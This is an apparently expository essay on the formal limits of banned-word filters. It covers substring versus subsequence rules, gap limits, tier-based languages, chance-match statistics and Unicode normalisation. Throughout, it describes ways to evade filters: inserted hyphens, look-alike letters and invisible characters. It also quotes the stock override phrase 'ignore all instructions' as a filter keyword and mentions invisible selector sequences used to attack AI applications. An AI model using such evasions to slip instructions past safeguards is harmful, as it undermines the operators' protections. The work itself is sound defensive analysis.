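The first string contains "aba" as a substring, but the second does not, because its neighbouring a's always have two b's between them. After the opening a, each string has four blocks, and each block contains both an a and a b. Both strings therefore contain every pattern of up to three a's and b's as a subsequence, since the pattern's first letter can come from the first block, its second from the second block and its third from the third. Neither string contains a pattern with any other letter. Every test, and every combination of tests, therefore gives the same result on both strings.

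The proof still works if the tests can also check how a text begins and ends, because both strings begin and end with an a and have enough blocks in between to supply the remaining letters of any pattern. Without such checks, subsequence tests cannot even express a rule about the first letter of a text.

For an operator, this rules out a natural compromise, a filter that blocks "hat" when the letters are together but passes them when they are scattered. Consider these two strings:

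- h-a-t-h-a-t-h-a-t-
- hath-a-t-h-a-t-h-a-t-

Of the strings "h-a-t-h-a-t-h-a-t-" and "h-a-t-h-a-t-h-a-t-hat", only the second contains "hat" as a substring. Both contain, as subsequences, every sequence of up to three symbols made from h, a, t and the hyphen, so no combination of subsequence tests of up to three symbols can tell them apart. Adding more copies of "h-a-t-" to the start of both strings defeats longer tests in the same way.

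If texts have a maximum length, some combination of subsequence tests can enforce the ban on the substring "aba", because Rogers and colleagues show that every finite language is piecewise testable. But it is not practical. With a limit of 1,000 characters, both of Engels and colleagues' strings fit for every m up to 332, so any such combination needs at least one test of 333 or more letters.

Operators can instead combine both kinds of test in one pattern. The regular expression `red.*hat` requires the unbroken string "red", followed at any distance by the unbroken string "hat". Engels and colleagues prove that combinations of such mixed patterns are strictly more expressive than combinations of either kind alone. An attacker can still evade `red.*hat` by inserting a hyphen into "red".

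### How to tell which kind of rule a machine enforces

Aristote gives a test for whether insertion can defeat a filter that is a finite machine, such as one compiled from a complicated regular expression. The test runs in time polynomial in the size of the machine. For each state and symbol, it compares that state with the state the machine reaches after reading the symbol. If some continuation is blocked from the first state but not from the second, inserting the symbol before that continuation gets a blocked text through.

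When the substring machine for "hat" is in state "ha", it blocks if the next character is t. If a hyphen comes first, the machine returns to the start, and the t no longer leads to a block. The test therefore reports a failure, because the machine blocks "hat" but passes "ha-t". If the test finds no failure for any state and symbol, the blocked set is closed under insertion. Testing single symbols is enough, because any longer insertion can be made one symbol at a time.

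A rule can fail this test and still be a combination of subsequence tests, since "not" allows exceptions. Languages defined by such combinations are called piecewise testable, and Imre Simon found the criterion for them in the early 1970s. Two strings are equivalent if swapping one for the other inside a text never changes the verdict. By Simon's theorem, a regular language is piecewise testable if and only if, whenever adding text around a string produces one that isn't equivalent to it, adding more text never produces a string equivalent to the original. This condition is the same as requiring the language's syntactic monoid, the algebra of these equivalence classes, to be "J-trivial".

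The substring rule for "hat" violates the condition. Adding a hyphen to "h" gives "h-", and adding another h gives "h-h", which is equivalent to "h". But "h" and "h-" are not equivalent, because adding "at" to the first gives "hat", which contains the banned word, while adding it to the second gives "h-at", which does not.

In the machine, the violation appears as a cycle between the start and state "h". The smallest machine for a piecewise testable language has no cycles except from a state to itself. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the machine for "begins with a" also meets it and that language is not piecewise testable. Trahtman (2003), in *Verification Tools for Checking some kinds of Testability*, describes software that tests for piecewise testability in time that grows with the square of the machine's size. An earlier algorithm by Stern took time proportional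 to the fifth power of the number of states, according to *Separability by Piecewise Testable Languages is PTime-Complete* (2017).

Finding how long the tests need to be is harder. *Testing Simon's congruence* (2018) reports that, for any fixed k of four or more, deciding whether tests of at most k symbols suffice is coNP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

For plain lists, Rogers and colleagues' original procedure built a candidate list for each length in turn and compared the resulting machine with the given one. This took exponential time, as any program that prints the list must in the worst case, because the list can be exponentially long. *On the Structure of Sets Testable in the Strict Sense* (Lambert 2025) gives a faster method that only determines whether a matching list exists. It uses the equivalence classes from Simon's theorem and orders them. One class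 ranks at or below another if replacing a string from the second with a string from the first never turns a passed text into a blocked one.

A language is strictly piecewise exactly when the class of the empty string ranks at or below every other class. Replacing part of a text with the empty string deletes that part, so the condition means that deletion never turns a passed text into a blocked one. The program checks this with one comparison per class, so its running time is linear in the number of classes.

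Identifying strictly local languages requires a richer algebra, built from sets of strings, because the ordering alone is not enough. Lambert expresses suffix substitution as an inequality with five variables, so trying every combination of values takes time proportional to the fifth power of the algebra's size.

The algebra can be much larger than the machine it comes from. Trahtman describes a machine with 28 states whose algebra has 22,126 elements. One comparison per element is still quick, but the fifth power of 22,126 is more than 10²¹, and the algebra for the strictly local test is at least as large. If a filter already exists as a machine, Rogers and Lambert's check on pairs of states is the more practical way to find out whether a plain list of substrings could replace it.

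## Chance matches and patterns with limited gaps

An operator considering a subsequence rule needs to know how often it will block innocent texts like "The bus was late." This is easy to calculate for random text.

### The false-positive rate on random letters

Suppose a text has n letters, each chosen independently from an alphabet of q equally likely letters. Wherever the subsequence filter's pointer stands, the next letter of the text matches with probability 1/q, so the number of matches in n letters is like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The text contains a word of m letters exactly when that number reaches m, which has probability

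P = Σ C(n, j) (1/q)ʲ (1 − 1/q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from m to n.

With an alphabet of q letters, each letter of an m-letter word takes q letters of text to turn up on average, so the expected wait for the whole word is mq letters. For a six-letter word and a 26-letter alphabet, that is 156 letters, or about 30 English words.

| Letters in the text | Chance of a six-letter word as a subsequence | Chance of the same word as a substring |
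|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2% | 1 in 6.9 million |
| 156 | 56% | 1 in 2.0 million |
| 300 | 97.5% | 1 in 1.0 million |

The last column multiplies the number of starting positions, n − 5, by the chance of six correct letters in a row, 1/26⁶.

Lengthening an entry reduces chance matches much less under the subsequence rule than under the substring rule. Each extra letter adds 26 to the expected number of random letters before a subsequence match, but multiplies the expected number before a substring match by about 26. Under the subsequence rule, an entry needs at least 21 letters to block fewer than 1% of random 300-letter texts.

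If all letters are equally likely, a subsequence filter has the same false-positive rate for any two words of the same length, such as "fedora" and "aaaaaa". *Reliable detection of episodes in event sequences* (Gwadera, Atallah and Szpankowski, 2005) gives a formula for the number of texts of a given length that contain a pattern as a subsequence, and it depends only on the length of the pattern and the size of the alphabet. For example, of the eight three-letter texts over the alphabet {a, b}, four contain "ab" as a subsequence and four contain "aa". The choice of word does affect substring matches, because some words can overlap themselves. Four of the eight texts contain "ab" as a substring, but only three contain "aa", because "aaa" contains it twice.

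### English letters and long lists

English letters are not equally likely, and common letters turn up sooner. Gwadera and colleagues handle this by looking at the last letter of the text. Let P(n, m) be the chance that n letters contain the first m letters of the word, and let pₘ be the frequency of the word's m-th letter. Then

P(n, m) = (1 − pₘ) P(n − 1, m) + pₘ P(n − 1, m − 1).

For a text of n letters to contain an m-letter word as a subsequence, its first n − 1 letters must contain the whole word, unless the text's last letter matches the word's last letter. In that case, they only need to contain the word's first m − 1 letters.

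In English, the rounded frequencies of the letters in "fedora" are 2.2% for f, 12.7% for e, 4.3% for d, 7.5% for o, 6.0% for r and 8.2% for a. The expected wait for the word to appear as a subsequence is the sum of 1/p over the six letters, which is 119 letters, compared with 156 if all 26 letters were equally likely. The f alone accounts for 45 of the 119. The word appears as a subsequence in about 6% of 50-letter texts, 79% of 156-letter texts and 99% of 300-letter texts. Under this model, the order of the letters has no effect, so "fedora" spelled backwards appears at the same rate.

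Short words produce many more chance matches. The expected wait for "hat" is about 40 letters, and about 74% of 50-letter texts contain it. Long phrases can also match by chance. Cloudera's sample keyword "ignore all instructions" has 21 letters, but most of them are common, so the expected wait is about 390 letters. As a character-level subsequence rule, it would block almost every document of 1,000 letters.

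Suppose the operator has a list of 1,000 six-letter words. If all letters are equally likely, a random text of 30 letters, which is shorter than a typical sentence, contains an average of 0.9 of these words as subsequences. The average rises to 12 for 50 letters, 558 for 156 letters and 975 for 300 letters. The same list used as a substring blocklist would block about one in 1,000 random 300-letter texts. A real list is likely to produce more chance subsequence matches than these figures, since it contains shorter words and its words use common letters.

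A plain subsequence list could work only on very short texts. For random 12-letter usernames, the list of 1,000 words gives a false alarm about once in 400 names. For messages of ordinary length, the rule gives too many false alarms to be usable, even though it always catches a listed word with characters inserted.

### Hidden words in *Hamlet*

Letters in real text are not independent, so these calculations could be far off. In *Hidden Word Statistics*, Flajolet, Szpankowski and Vallée checked a closely related calculation against Shakespeare. They count how many ways a text contains a pattern, rather than testing only whether it does. For example, "hidden pattern" contains "date" in four ways, because it has two d's before the a and two t's after it.

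If the letters of a text are independent, the expected number of ways an m-letter word appears as a subsequence is the number of sets of m positions in the text multiplied by the probability of the word. A random text of 300 equally likely letters contains a given six-letter word in about 3,100 ways on average, so finding one of them is unremarkable.

Flajolet and colleagues searched the 120,057 letters of *Hamlet* for "thelawisgaussian" and its reverse, allowing any distance between matched letters. From the play's letter frequencies, they expected about 1.330 × 10⁴⁸ occurrences of each. They found 1.366 × 10⁴⁸ of the phrase and 1.388 × 10⁴⁸ of its reverse, both within 5% of the estimate. English letters depend on their neighbours, but this hardly affects the count when the gaps can be any length.

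Estimates from letter frequencies are much less accurate when the letters must be close together. From letter frequencies alone, "the" should occur as a substring 85 times in the play, but it occurs 1,972 times. When Flajolet and colleagues limited the distance between neighbouring letters of their phrase to 20, they found about twice as many occurrences as expected, and about 30% fewer than expected for the reversed phrase. These estimates are therefore good for subsequence rules but poor for substring rules, particularly if the banned string is common in English. For example, "hat" should occur as a substring about once in 2,200 letters, but it is part of every "that" and "what".

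Flajolet and colleagues also mention the "Bible codes", messages that enthusiasts claim to find by picking out spaced letters from scripture. They remark that any pattern chosen in advance will probably turn up in any text if the searcher allows enough freedom in spacing and spelling. The filter `h.*a.*t` allows gaps of any length between its letters.

### Alarm thresholds

Flajolet and colleagues studied the problem because of intrusion detection, where a program searches a log of computer events for traces of an attack. The steps of an attack appear in the log as a subsequence because unrelated events come between them. Like a subsequence filter, the program can therefore find matches that arise by chance, so the researchers propose raising an alarm only when the pattern occurs more often than chance would explain.

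Gwadera and colleagues slide a window of w events along the log and count the windows that contain the pattern. Their example is three failed logins, which are suspicious in quick succession but harmless over a month. For n windows, the expected count is n times the probability P(w, m) from the formula above. They prove that the count is approximately normally distributed when n is large, so an operator can choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 1 in 100,000, and calculate the threshold from it. An alarm can also go off when the count is too low, which could mean that someone is suppressing events.

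They tested the formula on *War and Peace*. They took letter frequencies from the first five chapters, then counted the windows in the sixth that contained "gwadera" as a subsequence, for window sizes from 13 to 600 letters. The predicted share of windows was off by about 12% on average. *Detection of Significant Sets of Episodes in Event Sequences* (Atallah, Gwadera and Szpankowski, 2004) applies the approach to many patterns at once, as a blocklist would require. Gwadera's thesis, *Reliable identification of significant sets of episodes in event sequences*, replaces the assumption that letters are independent with a model in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. This should deal better with strings like "the".

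A window is useful only if it is short. By Gwadera and colleagues' approximation, windows longer than about 225 letters contain "fedora" by chance more than 95% of the time. A window of 30 letters contains the word by chance only about 0.7% of the time, but a document of 10,000 letters has nearly 10,000 such windows, and about 65 of them would contain it.

Counting matches works for intrusion detection because an attack can produce extra matches, but a banned-word filter must catch a word that appears only once. One "f-e-d-o-r-a" in the 10,000-letter document adds about 20 matching windows to the roughly 65 that occur by chance, and chance matches come in clusters, so the total would probably stay within its normal range. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms would miss the word. The filter needs a rule under which even a single match is unlikely to be due to chance.

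### Limiting the gaps

The simplest such rule sets a gap limit g, the largest number of symbols allowed between neighbouring letters of the pattern. With a limit of two, the rule for "hat" is the regular expression `h.{0,2}a.{0,2}t`. It blocks "hat", "h.a.t" and "hxaqt", but allows "The bus was late.", where seven symbols separate the h from the nearest a. It still blocks "that" and "fish at noon", where only a space separates the h from "at".

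When every gap is limited to g characters, Flajolet and colleagues' formula for the expected number of chance matches is approximately n(g + 1)ᵐ⁻¹π, where π is the product of the probabilities of the word's letters. There are about n places for the first letter, and each later letter has g + 1 possible positions. For a six-letter word in a text of 300 letters, with all letters equally likely, the formula gives about 0.0002 matches for g = 2 and 0.16 for g = 10. The table allows for matches that would run past the end of the text, which lowers the second figure to 0.14.

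| Gap limit | Expected matches, equally likely letters | Expected matches for "fedora", English frequencies | Largest substring list needed | Inserted symbols that defeat the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (substring) | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.9 | 6.8 × 10⁷⁰ | 11 |
| none (subsequence) | 3,100 | 43,000 | no finite list | no number is enough |

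English letter frequencies make "fedora" about 14 times as likely as the average six-letter string, so a limit of ten is useless for that word. Chance matches accumulate across a list of words, even with a limit of two, which looks safe for one word. If all letters were equally likely, 1,000 six-letter words with g = 2 would produce about 0.23 chance matches per 300-letter text, so up to about a fifth of innocent texts would set off the filter. The estimate is least reliable when the letters are close together, as the *Hamlet* example showed.

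### A gap limit is a substring list in disguise

A pattern with a gap limit looks like a subsequence rule, but over a fixed alphabet it is equivalent to a finite list of banned substrings. Each gap holds between zero and g symbols, so there are 1 + q + … + q^g ways to fill it, and a word of m letters has m − 1 gaps. The list therefore has at most

(1 + q + q² + … + q^g)ᵐ⁻¹ entries.

For 26 letters and g = 2, there are 703 ways to fill a gap, so a six-letter word needs up to 703⁵ entries, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁴. The true number is a little lower, since some fillings produce the same string and some entries contain others. The regular expression for the same rule, `f.{0,2}e.{0,2}d.{0,2}o.{0,2}r.{0,2}a`, has 36 characters.

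The variants of a single three-letter word with at most one character inserted in each gap can nearly fill a commercial word list. For "hat", each of the two gaps can be empty or hold any of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, which takes up to 96² = 9,216 entries, not counting accented letters or invisible characters. Microsoft allows 10,000 terms per list.

Since the rule is equivalent to a finite list, it has a window length of m + (m − 1)g symbols, or 16 for "fedora" with g = 2. All the limits on substring lists therefore apply to it. An attacker can defeat it by inserting g + 1 symbols in a single gap. For example, "f---edora" gets past a limit of two but is still easy to read. Raising the limit to ten forces the attacker to insert eleven symbols, which spoils the word for a human reader only if the symbols are visible.

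The operator places the filter between the substring and subsequence rules by choosing g, the maximum number of characters allowed between consecutive letters of a word. Each increase of one in g forces the attacker to insert one more symbol, but for a six-letter word the number of chance matches grows roughly as the fifth power of g + 1. Longer words start from a much lower rate of chance matches, so the filter can allow wider gaps for them than for short words.

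### Patterns that mix both kinds

Keeping some of the letters together, as the mixed pattern `red.*hat` does, also reduces chance matches. If a star stands for `.*`, the pattern ab\*bc matches "abbc" and "ab, then bc". It does not match "abc", because the single b cannot belong to both pieces.

Mixed patterns suit phrases. The pattern ignore\*all\*instructions catches "ignore all previous instructions", which Cloudera's keyword misses when matched as a substring, and it matches only if three whole words appear in order. It will still wrongly match a long manual that contains the three words in order but pages apart, though a limit of, say, 30 characters on each gap would prevent most of these false matches.

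Flajolet and colleagues tested phrase matching on *Hamlet*, using words as the symbols. They replaced each word with a code for its approximate sound, which left 1,625 different symbols in a text of 30,316 words. They then searched for "who is the king", with each word at most 100 words after the previous one. The phrase occurred in 1,038 ways, 1.4 times as many as the word frequencies predicted. So a generous gap limit produces many chance matches for phrases too, at least in this play.

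Engels and colleagues describe exactly what mixed patterns can express in terms of star-free languages. These are the languages definable from single symbols by joining strings end to end and combining the results with "and", "or" and "not", without an operator for unlimited repetition. The set of all strings is star-free because it is the complement of the empty set.

The dot-depth of a star-free language measures how deeply its definition has to nest the joining operation, which mathematicians write as a dot. A definition at depth zero uses no joining. At depth one, a definition may join depth-zero pieces and then combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". The mixed pattern ab\*bc is a single join of five pieces: a, b, any string, b and c. Allowing any string before and after the pattern defines the texts that the filter blocks, without nesting any joins.

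Engels and colleagues prove that combinations of mixed patterns, including patterns tied to the beginning or end of a text, define exactly the star-free languages of dot-depth at most one. To translate patterns into expressions, they replace each star with "any string". To translate expressions into patterns, they show that any depth-zero piece is a choice among a few simple ones, such as one particular symbol or any string of at least two symbols, and each of these has an equivalent in the pattern notation.

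Both kinds of blocklist belong to this class, and so does counting up to a fixed number. For example, the rule "block the text if 'free' occurs three times" is the pattern free\*free\*free. A rule that blocks "hat" except inside quotation marks does not belong to the class, because it depends on whether the number of preceding quotation marks is odd or even, and no star-free language, at any depth, can express that. A machine with a few states can easily apply the rule, so the limit applies to patterns and not to simple programs.

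### Wildcards when the alphabet is open

The dot in a regular expression is a wildcard that stands for any single symbol. Over a fixed alphabet, a pattern with a dot is only an abbreviation for a list of strings. If the alphabet is {a, b, c}, then "c.a" means "caa", "cba" or "cca".

Engels and colleagues consider databases, where new symbols can appear at any time, and show that wildcards can then express rules that no combination of wildcard-free tests can. Their example is the rule "the text has exactly one symbol". Suppose a combination of substring and subsequence tests without wildcards could express this rule. The tests mention only finitely many symbols, so there is a symbol c that none of them mentions. Both "c" and "cc" fail every test that requires another symbol, so the combination gives the same result for both, even though only "c" has exactly one symbol.

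The same argument applies to gap limits. Suppose the rule for "hat" with g = 1 is written without wildcards, and let □ be a symbol that does not appear in the rule. The rule should block "h□at" and pass "h□□at". Any test that does not contain □ gives the same result on both strings, so the rule gets one of them wrong.

Unicode is open in this sense because the Consortium keeps adding characters. An operator who lists every character that exists today will miss those added in the next version. In principle the list could cover all 1,114,112 codes that Unicode could ever assign, but "hat" with one symbol per gap would then need about 1.2 × 10¹² entries. The dot matches any of these codes, provided that the matching software treats a character as one symbol rather than several bytes.

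Engels and colleagues also study wildcards that must stand for the same symbol each time they occur. A filter could use one to look for "hat" with the same unknown symbol in both gaps, which many regular-expression tools write as `h(.)a\1t`. This pattern matches "h-a-t" and "h\*a\*t" but not "hxaqt". On random letters, it matches one twenty-sixth as often as a pattern with two independent wildcards. An attacker who alternates between two padding characters evades it. Over an open alphabet, each additional wildcard of this kind lets the rules express something they could not express with fewer.

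### How hard matching becomes

A plain subsequence filter can take the first letter that fits, but this can fail when gaps are limited. In "h---hat" with g = 2, the first h is too far from the a, so the filter has to use the second. To handle such cases, the filter can store, for each letter of the word, the latest position at which it has matched the word up to and including that letter. The latest position is always the best one to continue from because it leaves the smallest gap. For "fedora", the filter stores at most six numbers and makes at most six comparisons per character.

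Compiling the rule into a machine that is in one state at a time requires far more computing resources. With g = 10, the machine has to record how long ago it matched each of five beginnings of "fedora", with 12 possibilities for each. It could therefore need nearly 250,000 states for one word. Flajolet and colleagues call such machines prohibitive in most practical applications, because the resources they need grow exponentially with the size of the pattern.

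*Subsequences With Gap Constraints* (Day, Kosche and colleagues, 2022) studies rules that limit both the length and the contents of each gap. It gives an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the length of the text multiplied by the size of the constraints. It also shows that no algorithm can be substantially faster unless a standard conjecture is false, namely that finding two perpendicular vectors, one from each of two large collections, takes about as long as comparing every pair. This limit matters little for a filter, since 300 characters times five gaps takes very little computation.

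Day and colleagues consider a much harder question about gap limits: whether two texts contain the same gap-limited patterns of a given length. If they do, every rule that looks for such patterns gives the same result on both. A program can answer this question quickly when gaps are unlimited, but gap limits make it intractable, even with a two-letter alphabet and small fixed limits.

An operator may also want to limit the distance between letters that are not neighbours, for example by requiring that all of "fedora" fits into 20 characters. In *Subsequences With Generalised Gap Constraints*, Manea, Richardsen and Schmid (2024) allow a constraint between any two letters of the pattern and prove that matching is then NP-complete in general, so probably no method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from constraints that partly overlap, such as one between the first and third letters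 and another between the second and fourth. Matching takes polynomial time if every pair of constraints is either nested or side by side, or if the number of constraints is fixed.

Their hardness proof uses constraints more complicated than a minimum and maximum length, and it left open whether plain length limits are hard when they overlap. *Tractable Gap-Constraint Languages for Complex Event Recognition* (Amarilli, Manea and colleagues, 2026) shows that they are not. The algorithm starts with the pattern's letters at the first positions of the text and moves a letter to the right whenever it does not match or breaks a constraint. Given two valid placements of the pattern, taking the earlier position for each letter also gives a valid placement. So if the pattern can be placed at all, there is a leftmost placement, and the algorithm never moves a letter past its position there or has to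 move one back. The running time is proportional to the length of the text multiplied by the combined size of the pattern and its constraints.

The method works for every set of permitted gaps that is "left-convex", meaning that whenever one permitted gap contains another, the part of the larger gap from its beginning to the end of the smaller one is also permitted. Length limits have this property, but the set containing only "aa" and the empty string does not, because the empty string occurs in the middle of "aa" and "a" is not permitted. Amarilli and colleagues prove that adding this one set to length limits makes the problem NP-complete again.

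Left-convex sets include length limits that ignore certain symbols, which could be useful to a filter. A rule for "hat" could allow at most two visible characters in each gap and any number of invisible ones. Invisible padding would not defeat this rule because it would not count towards the limit, and the bus sentence would still pass. No finite list of substrings can express the rule, since the gaps can be of any length. The operator has to decide in advance which characters to ignore, and a filter with that list could also delete those characters before matching.

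## Removing junk characters before matching

The usual remedy for inserted characters is to delete every character in a fixed junk set and then run an ordinary substring filter on what remains. Suppose the junk set consists of the full stop, the hyphen and the space. The filter reduces "h.a.t" and "h - a - t" to "hat" and blocks both. It blocks the word however many junk characters are inserted, even a million hyphens between the h and the a, which would get past any practical gap limit. But it misses the word if even one character from outside the junk set is inserted, as in "hxat".

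### Tier-based strictly local languages

The class of rules that this method can enforce comes from linguistics. Many languages have rules about certain sounds that apply no matter how many other sounds come between them. Phonologists describe such a rule by copying the relevant sounds onto a separate level, called a tier, and ignoring the rest. On the vowel tier, the Finnish word "päivää" ("hello") is "äiää". Heinz, Rawal and Tanner turned this idea into a class of formal languages in *Tier-based Strictly Local Constraints for Phonology* (2011).

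A tier T is a subset of the alphabet Σ. An erasing function deletes every symbol outside T and keeps the others in order. With T = {b, c}, it turns "aabaaacaaabaa" into "bcb". A tier-based strictly k-local language is defined by a tier and a list of forbidden substrings, each at most k symbols long, including any markers for the beginning and end. The language contains exactly the texts that have none of these substrings after erasing.

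For a filter, T is the set of symbols it keeps, and the junk set J is everything else. If the banned word is "hat", the filter blocks the language

Σ\* h J\* a J\* t Σ\*,

where J\* is any run of junk, including none. This rule lies between the substring rule and the subsequence rule. With the three junk symbols above, it is the regular expression `h[-. ]*a[-. ]*t`.

In *Structure Sensitive Tier Projection*, De Santo and Graf (2019) break the definition into three steps: delete the symbols outside the tier, check the remainder against the list, and put arbitrary junk back in. A filter carries out only the first two. The third gives the full set of texts that the filter passes. It also shows that the filter always gives the same result for two texts that differ only in their junk, which is why the guarantee holds.

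The filter takes as little computation as a plain substring filter. It can skip the separate deletion step if the four-state machine for "hat" stays in its current state whenever it reads a junk symbol. When the machine reads the first hyphen in "h-a-t", it stays in state "h" instead of returning to the start.

If the junk set is empty, the rule is an ordinary substring rule, so the new class contains every strictly local language. It also contains rules that neither substring tests nor subsequence tests can express, such as the rule for "hat". The same padded strings that separate substring rules from subsequence rules show this. Deleting the hyphens turns "---h---at---" into "hat" but turns "---at---h---" into "ath". For subsequence tests, the padding must be a symbol outside the junk set, such as "x". The filter passes "hxaxtxhxaxtxhxaxtx" but blocks the same string with "hat" added at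 the end. Heinz and colleagues prove the same two limits for a rule that forbids "bb" and "cc" on the tier {b, c}.

Every language in the class is also provably star-free. The expression J\* can be rewritten without the star, using "not", because a run of junk is a string that does not contain a symbol from the tier.

### Choosing the junk set

Even with the largest possible junk set, this method catches fewer insertions than the subsequence rule. A filter for "hat" must keep h, a and t. If it deletes every other character, it catches "hxaqt" but misses "haat" and "htat", because the inserted letters are also in the word "hat".

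Two-letter words with different letters, such as "ab", are an exception. If the filter first deletes every character except a and b, any remaining text with an a somewhere before a b also has an a directly before a b. Banning the single substring "ab" is then enough to ban the subsequence "ab", which no finite list of substrings can do without the deletion.

A single junk set may not suit every word on a list. Suppose an operator wants to ban "hat" with any digits inserted, and also "4x4". The filter must keep the digit 4, or it could not recognise "4x4". It must also pass an h followed by a long run of 4s, and the same run followed by "at", because neither is banned. By suffix substitution, a plain list that passes both also passes the h followed by the run and then "at", which is "hat" with digits inserted. De Santo and Graf state more generally that combining two rules of this class with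 "and" can give a rule outside it. The operator can instead run two filters with different junk sets and block a text if either finds a match.

### The steps of a normalisation pipeline

Filters usually apply several cleaning steps, because deleting punctuation leaves a capital H or a Cyrillic а unchanged. Of the six steps in the table, three undo insertion and three undo replacement.

| Step | Edit it undoes | Example |
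|---|---|---|
| Compatibility forms | replacement | full-width "ｈａｔ" becomes "hat" |
| Case folding | replacement | "HAT" becomes "hat" |
| Invisible characters | insertion | "hat" with an invisible character after the h becomes "hat" |
| Look-alike folding | replacement | a Cyrillic а becomes a Latin a |
| Spacing repair | insertion | "h a t" becomes "hat" |
| Repeated letters | insertion | "haaat" becomes "hat" |

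The filter has to clean its own list the same way it cleans the texts. If it deletes spaces from every text but leaves the entry "red hat" unchanged, that entry can never match.

Unicode often has several ways to write the same text. For example, Ç can be a single character or a C followed by a combining cedilla. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) calls such pairs canonically equivalent, because they should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that may look different, such as a superscript 5 and an ordinary 5, or the ligature "ﬁ" and the letters f and i.

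The Unicode standard defines four normalisation forms. NFD splits combined characters into their parts, and NFC splits them and then recombines them where it can. NFKD and NFKC do the same, but also replace compatibility characters, such as full-width letters, with their plain equivalents. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying these two forms blindly to arbitrary text because they can remove distinctions that matter, such as by turning 2⁵ into 25. None of the four forms changes text that contains only ASCII characters (the basic English letters, digits and punctuation), so "h-a-t" stays the same.

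The choice between NFKC and NFKD affects how a filter can handle inserted accents. If an attacker adds a combining accent after the a in "hat", NFKC merges the two into á, which turns the insertion into a replacement. NFKD leaves the accent as a separate symbol, so the filter can delete it as junk. But if the filter deletes all accents, "résumé" and "resume" become identical.

A filter that checks a model's answer piece by piece has to normalise the text again around each join, because joining two normalised pieces does not always give a normalised text. For example, the second piece may begin with an accent that belongs to the last letter of the first.

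Case folding maps capital and small letters to a common form. EricSharkey (2018), in a W3C discussion, quotes the standard's definition of a caseless match, in which two strings are compared after applying NFD, case folding and NFD again. The first NFD matters only for a few characters that involve a Greek combining mark. A clean-up that also ignores compatibility differences has to fold case twice. The script letter ℋ has no small counterpart, so case folding doesn't change it until NFKD has converted it to an ordinary H. A pipeline that folds case only once should apply the compatibility step first.

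### Invisible characters that matter

Unicode marks certain characters as "default ignorable", which means software normally displays nothing for them. Deleting all of these characters defeats the invisible padding that Zhuo and colleagues used on exam questions, however many the attacker inserts.

Some of these characters are necessary, however. The zero-width non-joiner keeps two neighbouring letters from connecting, and the zero-width joiner makes characters combine. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of six Persian letters that mean "names of" without a non-joiner and "a letter" with one after the fourth. A filter that deletes the non-joiner cannot ban one of these words without banning the other. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka looks wrong without its joiner. Many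 emoji also depend on joiners. A woman emoji, a joiner and a laptop emoji display as one picture of a woman at a computer, but as two pictures without the joiner.

These errors do little damage if the filter cleans a copy for matching and passes on the original text, but they do more if the cleaned text replaces what the user wrote. Passing on the original is also risky, because the next program receives characters that the filter ignored. The default ignorable characters include the variation selectors, which choose between different forms of the character before them. The Consortium's announcement of Unicode 18.0 (September 2026) mentions research showing that invisible sequences of these selectors can be used to attack AI applications. The new version recommends that software make non-standard uses of them visible.

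A filter can also keep joiners only where they have a visible effect. The Unicode Consortium gives rules for doing this in identifiers such as usernames. One rule allows a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian example. The letters of "hat" do not connect, so the filter would still delete a non-joiner between them. The rules reduce visual confusion, but in Tamil most of the sequences they allow are still easy to confuse.

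### Look-alikes

For look-alikes, the same standard defines a "skeleton" of a string. A program computes it in four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete the default ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype from a table of look-alikes, so that a Cyrillic а becomes a Latin a.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings count as confusable if they have the same skeleton. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that this test can be overly inclusive. If X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, then X and Z also count as confusable, even if nobody would mistake one for the other.

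The skeleton is meant for comparing whole identifiers, and using it in a word filter produces some false matches. The table maps "m" to "rn" because the two look similar in many fonts. The skeleton of "ham" is therefore "harn", and a filter that looks for "harn" also blocks "harness". The chat server Ergo leaves out this mapping to reduce false positives, according to *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, a blog post by paultendo, who develops a look-alike library.

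The look-alike table can also conflict with the compatibility step. The old-fashioned long s, ſ, means s but looks like f, so NFKC turns it into s while the skeleton turns it into f. The two disagree on 31 characters, by paultendo's count. A filter that applies NFKC first never uses the table's entries for those characters. This is probably better for a word filter, since a reader who knows the long s reads it as s.

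The order in which a filter folds case and look-alikes also matters. Many fonts draw a capital I like a small l, so "heIp" with a capital I looks like "help". If the filter folds case first, the I becomes i and the word no longer matches "help". If it folds look-alikes first, it converts "heIp" to "help", but it also turns the I in "HIT" into an l and misses a ban on "hit". An operator who wants to catch both has to run both orders and block a text if either version matches.

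Because Unicode keeps growing (version 18.0 added 13,007 characters), the operator may prefer to list the characters to keep, such as the letters a to z, and treat everything else as junk. The filter must then fold look-alikes before it deletes junk. Otherwise, when "hat" is spelled with a Cyrillic а, the filter deletes that letter and looks for the word in "ht". A filter that keeps only a to z also deletes all text in other scripts, so it can only support a list of words in the Latin alphabet.

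### Spaces and repeated letters

The simplest way to undo inserted spaces is to delete every space, but this creates false matches where two words meet. "With a tray" becomes "withatray" and "such a thing" becomes "suchathing", both of which contain "hat". Longer entries are less likely to match by accident, but they still can. For example, "keep safe, Dora" contains "fedora" once the filter has folded case and deleted the punctuation and spaces. Whole-word matching cannot help, because the text no longer has word boundaries.

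Deleting spaces before matching produces far fewer false matches than a subsequence rule, because in random text a chance match is then only as likely as a substring match in the letters alone. The false matches are mainly a problem for short entries made of common letters.

A more selective filter deletes a space only if the letters on both sides stand alone. It turns "h a t" into "hat" and leaves "with a tray" unchanged, because the h and the t belong to longer words. The attacker can evade this filter by writing "ha t".

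A tier-based rule cannot delete some spaces and keep others, because its erasing function deletes either every copy of a symbol or none. De Santo and Graf define a larger class, the input-local tier-based languages, in which whether a symbol is kept may also depend on a fixed number of its neighbours. They needed it for languages such as Samala, where one rule about s-like sounds involves an n only if it directly follows such a sound.

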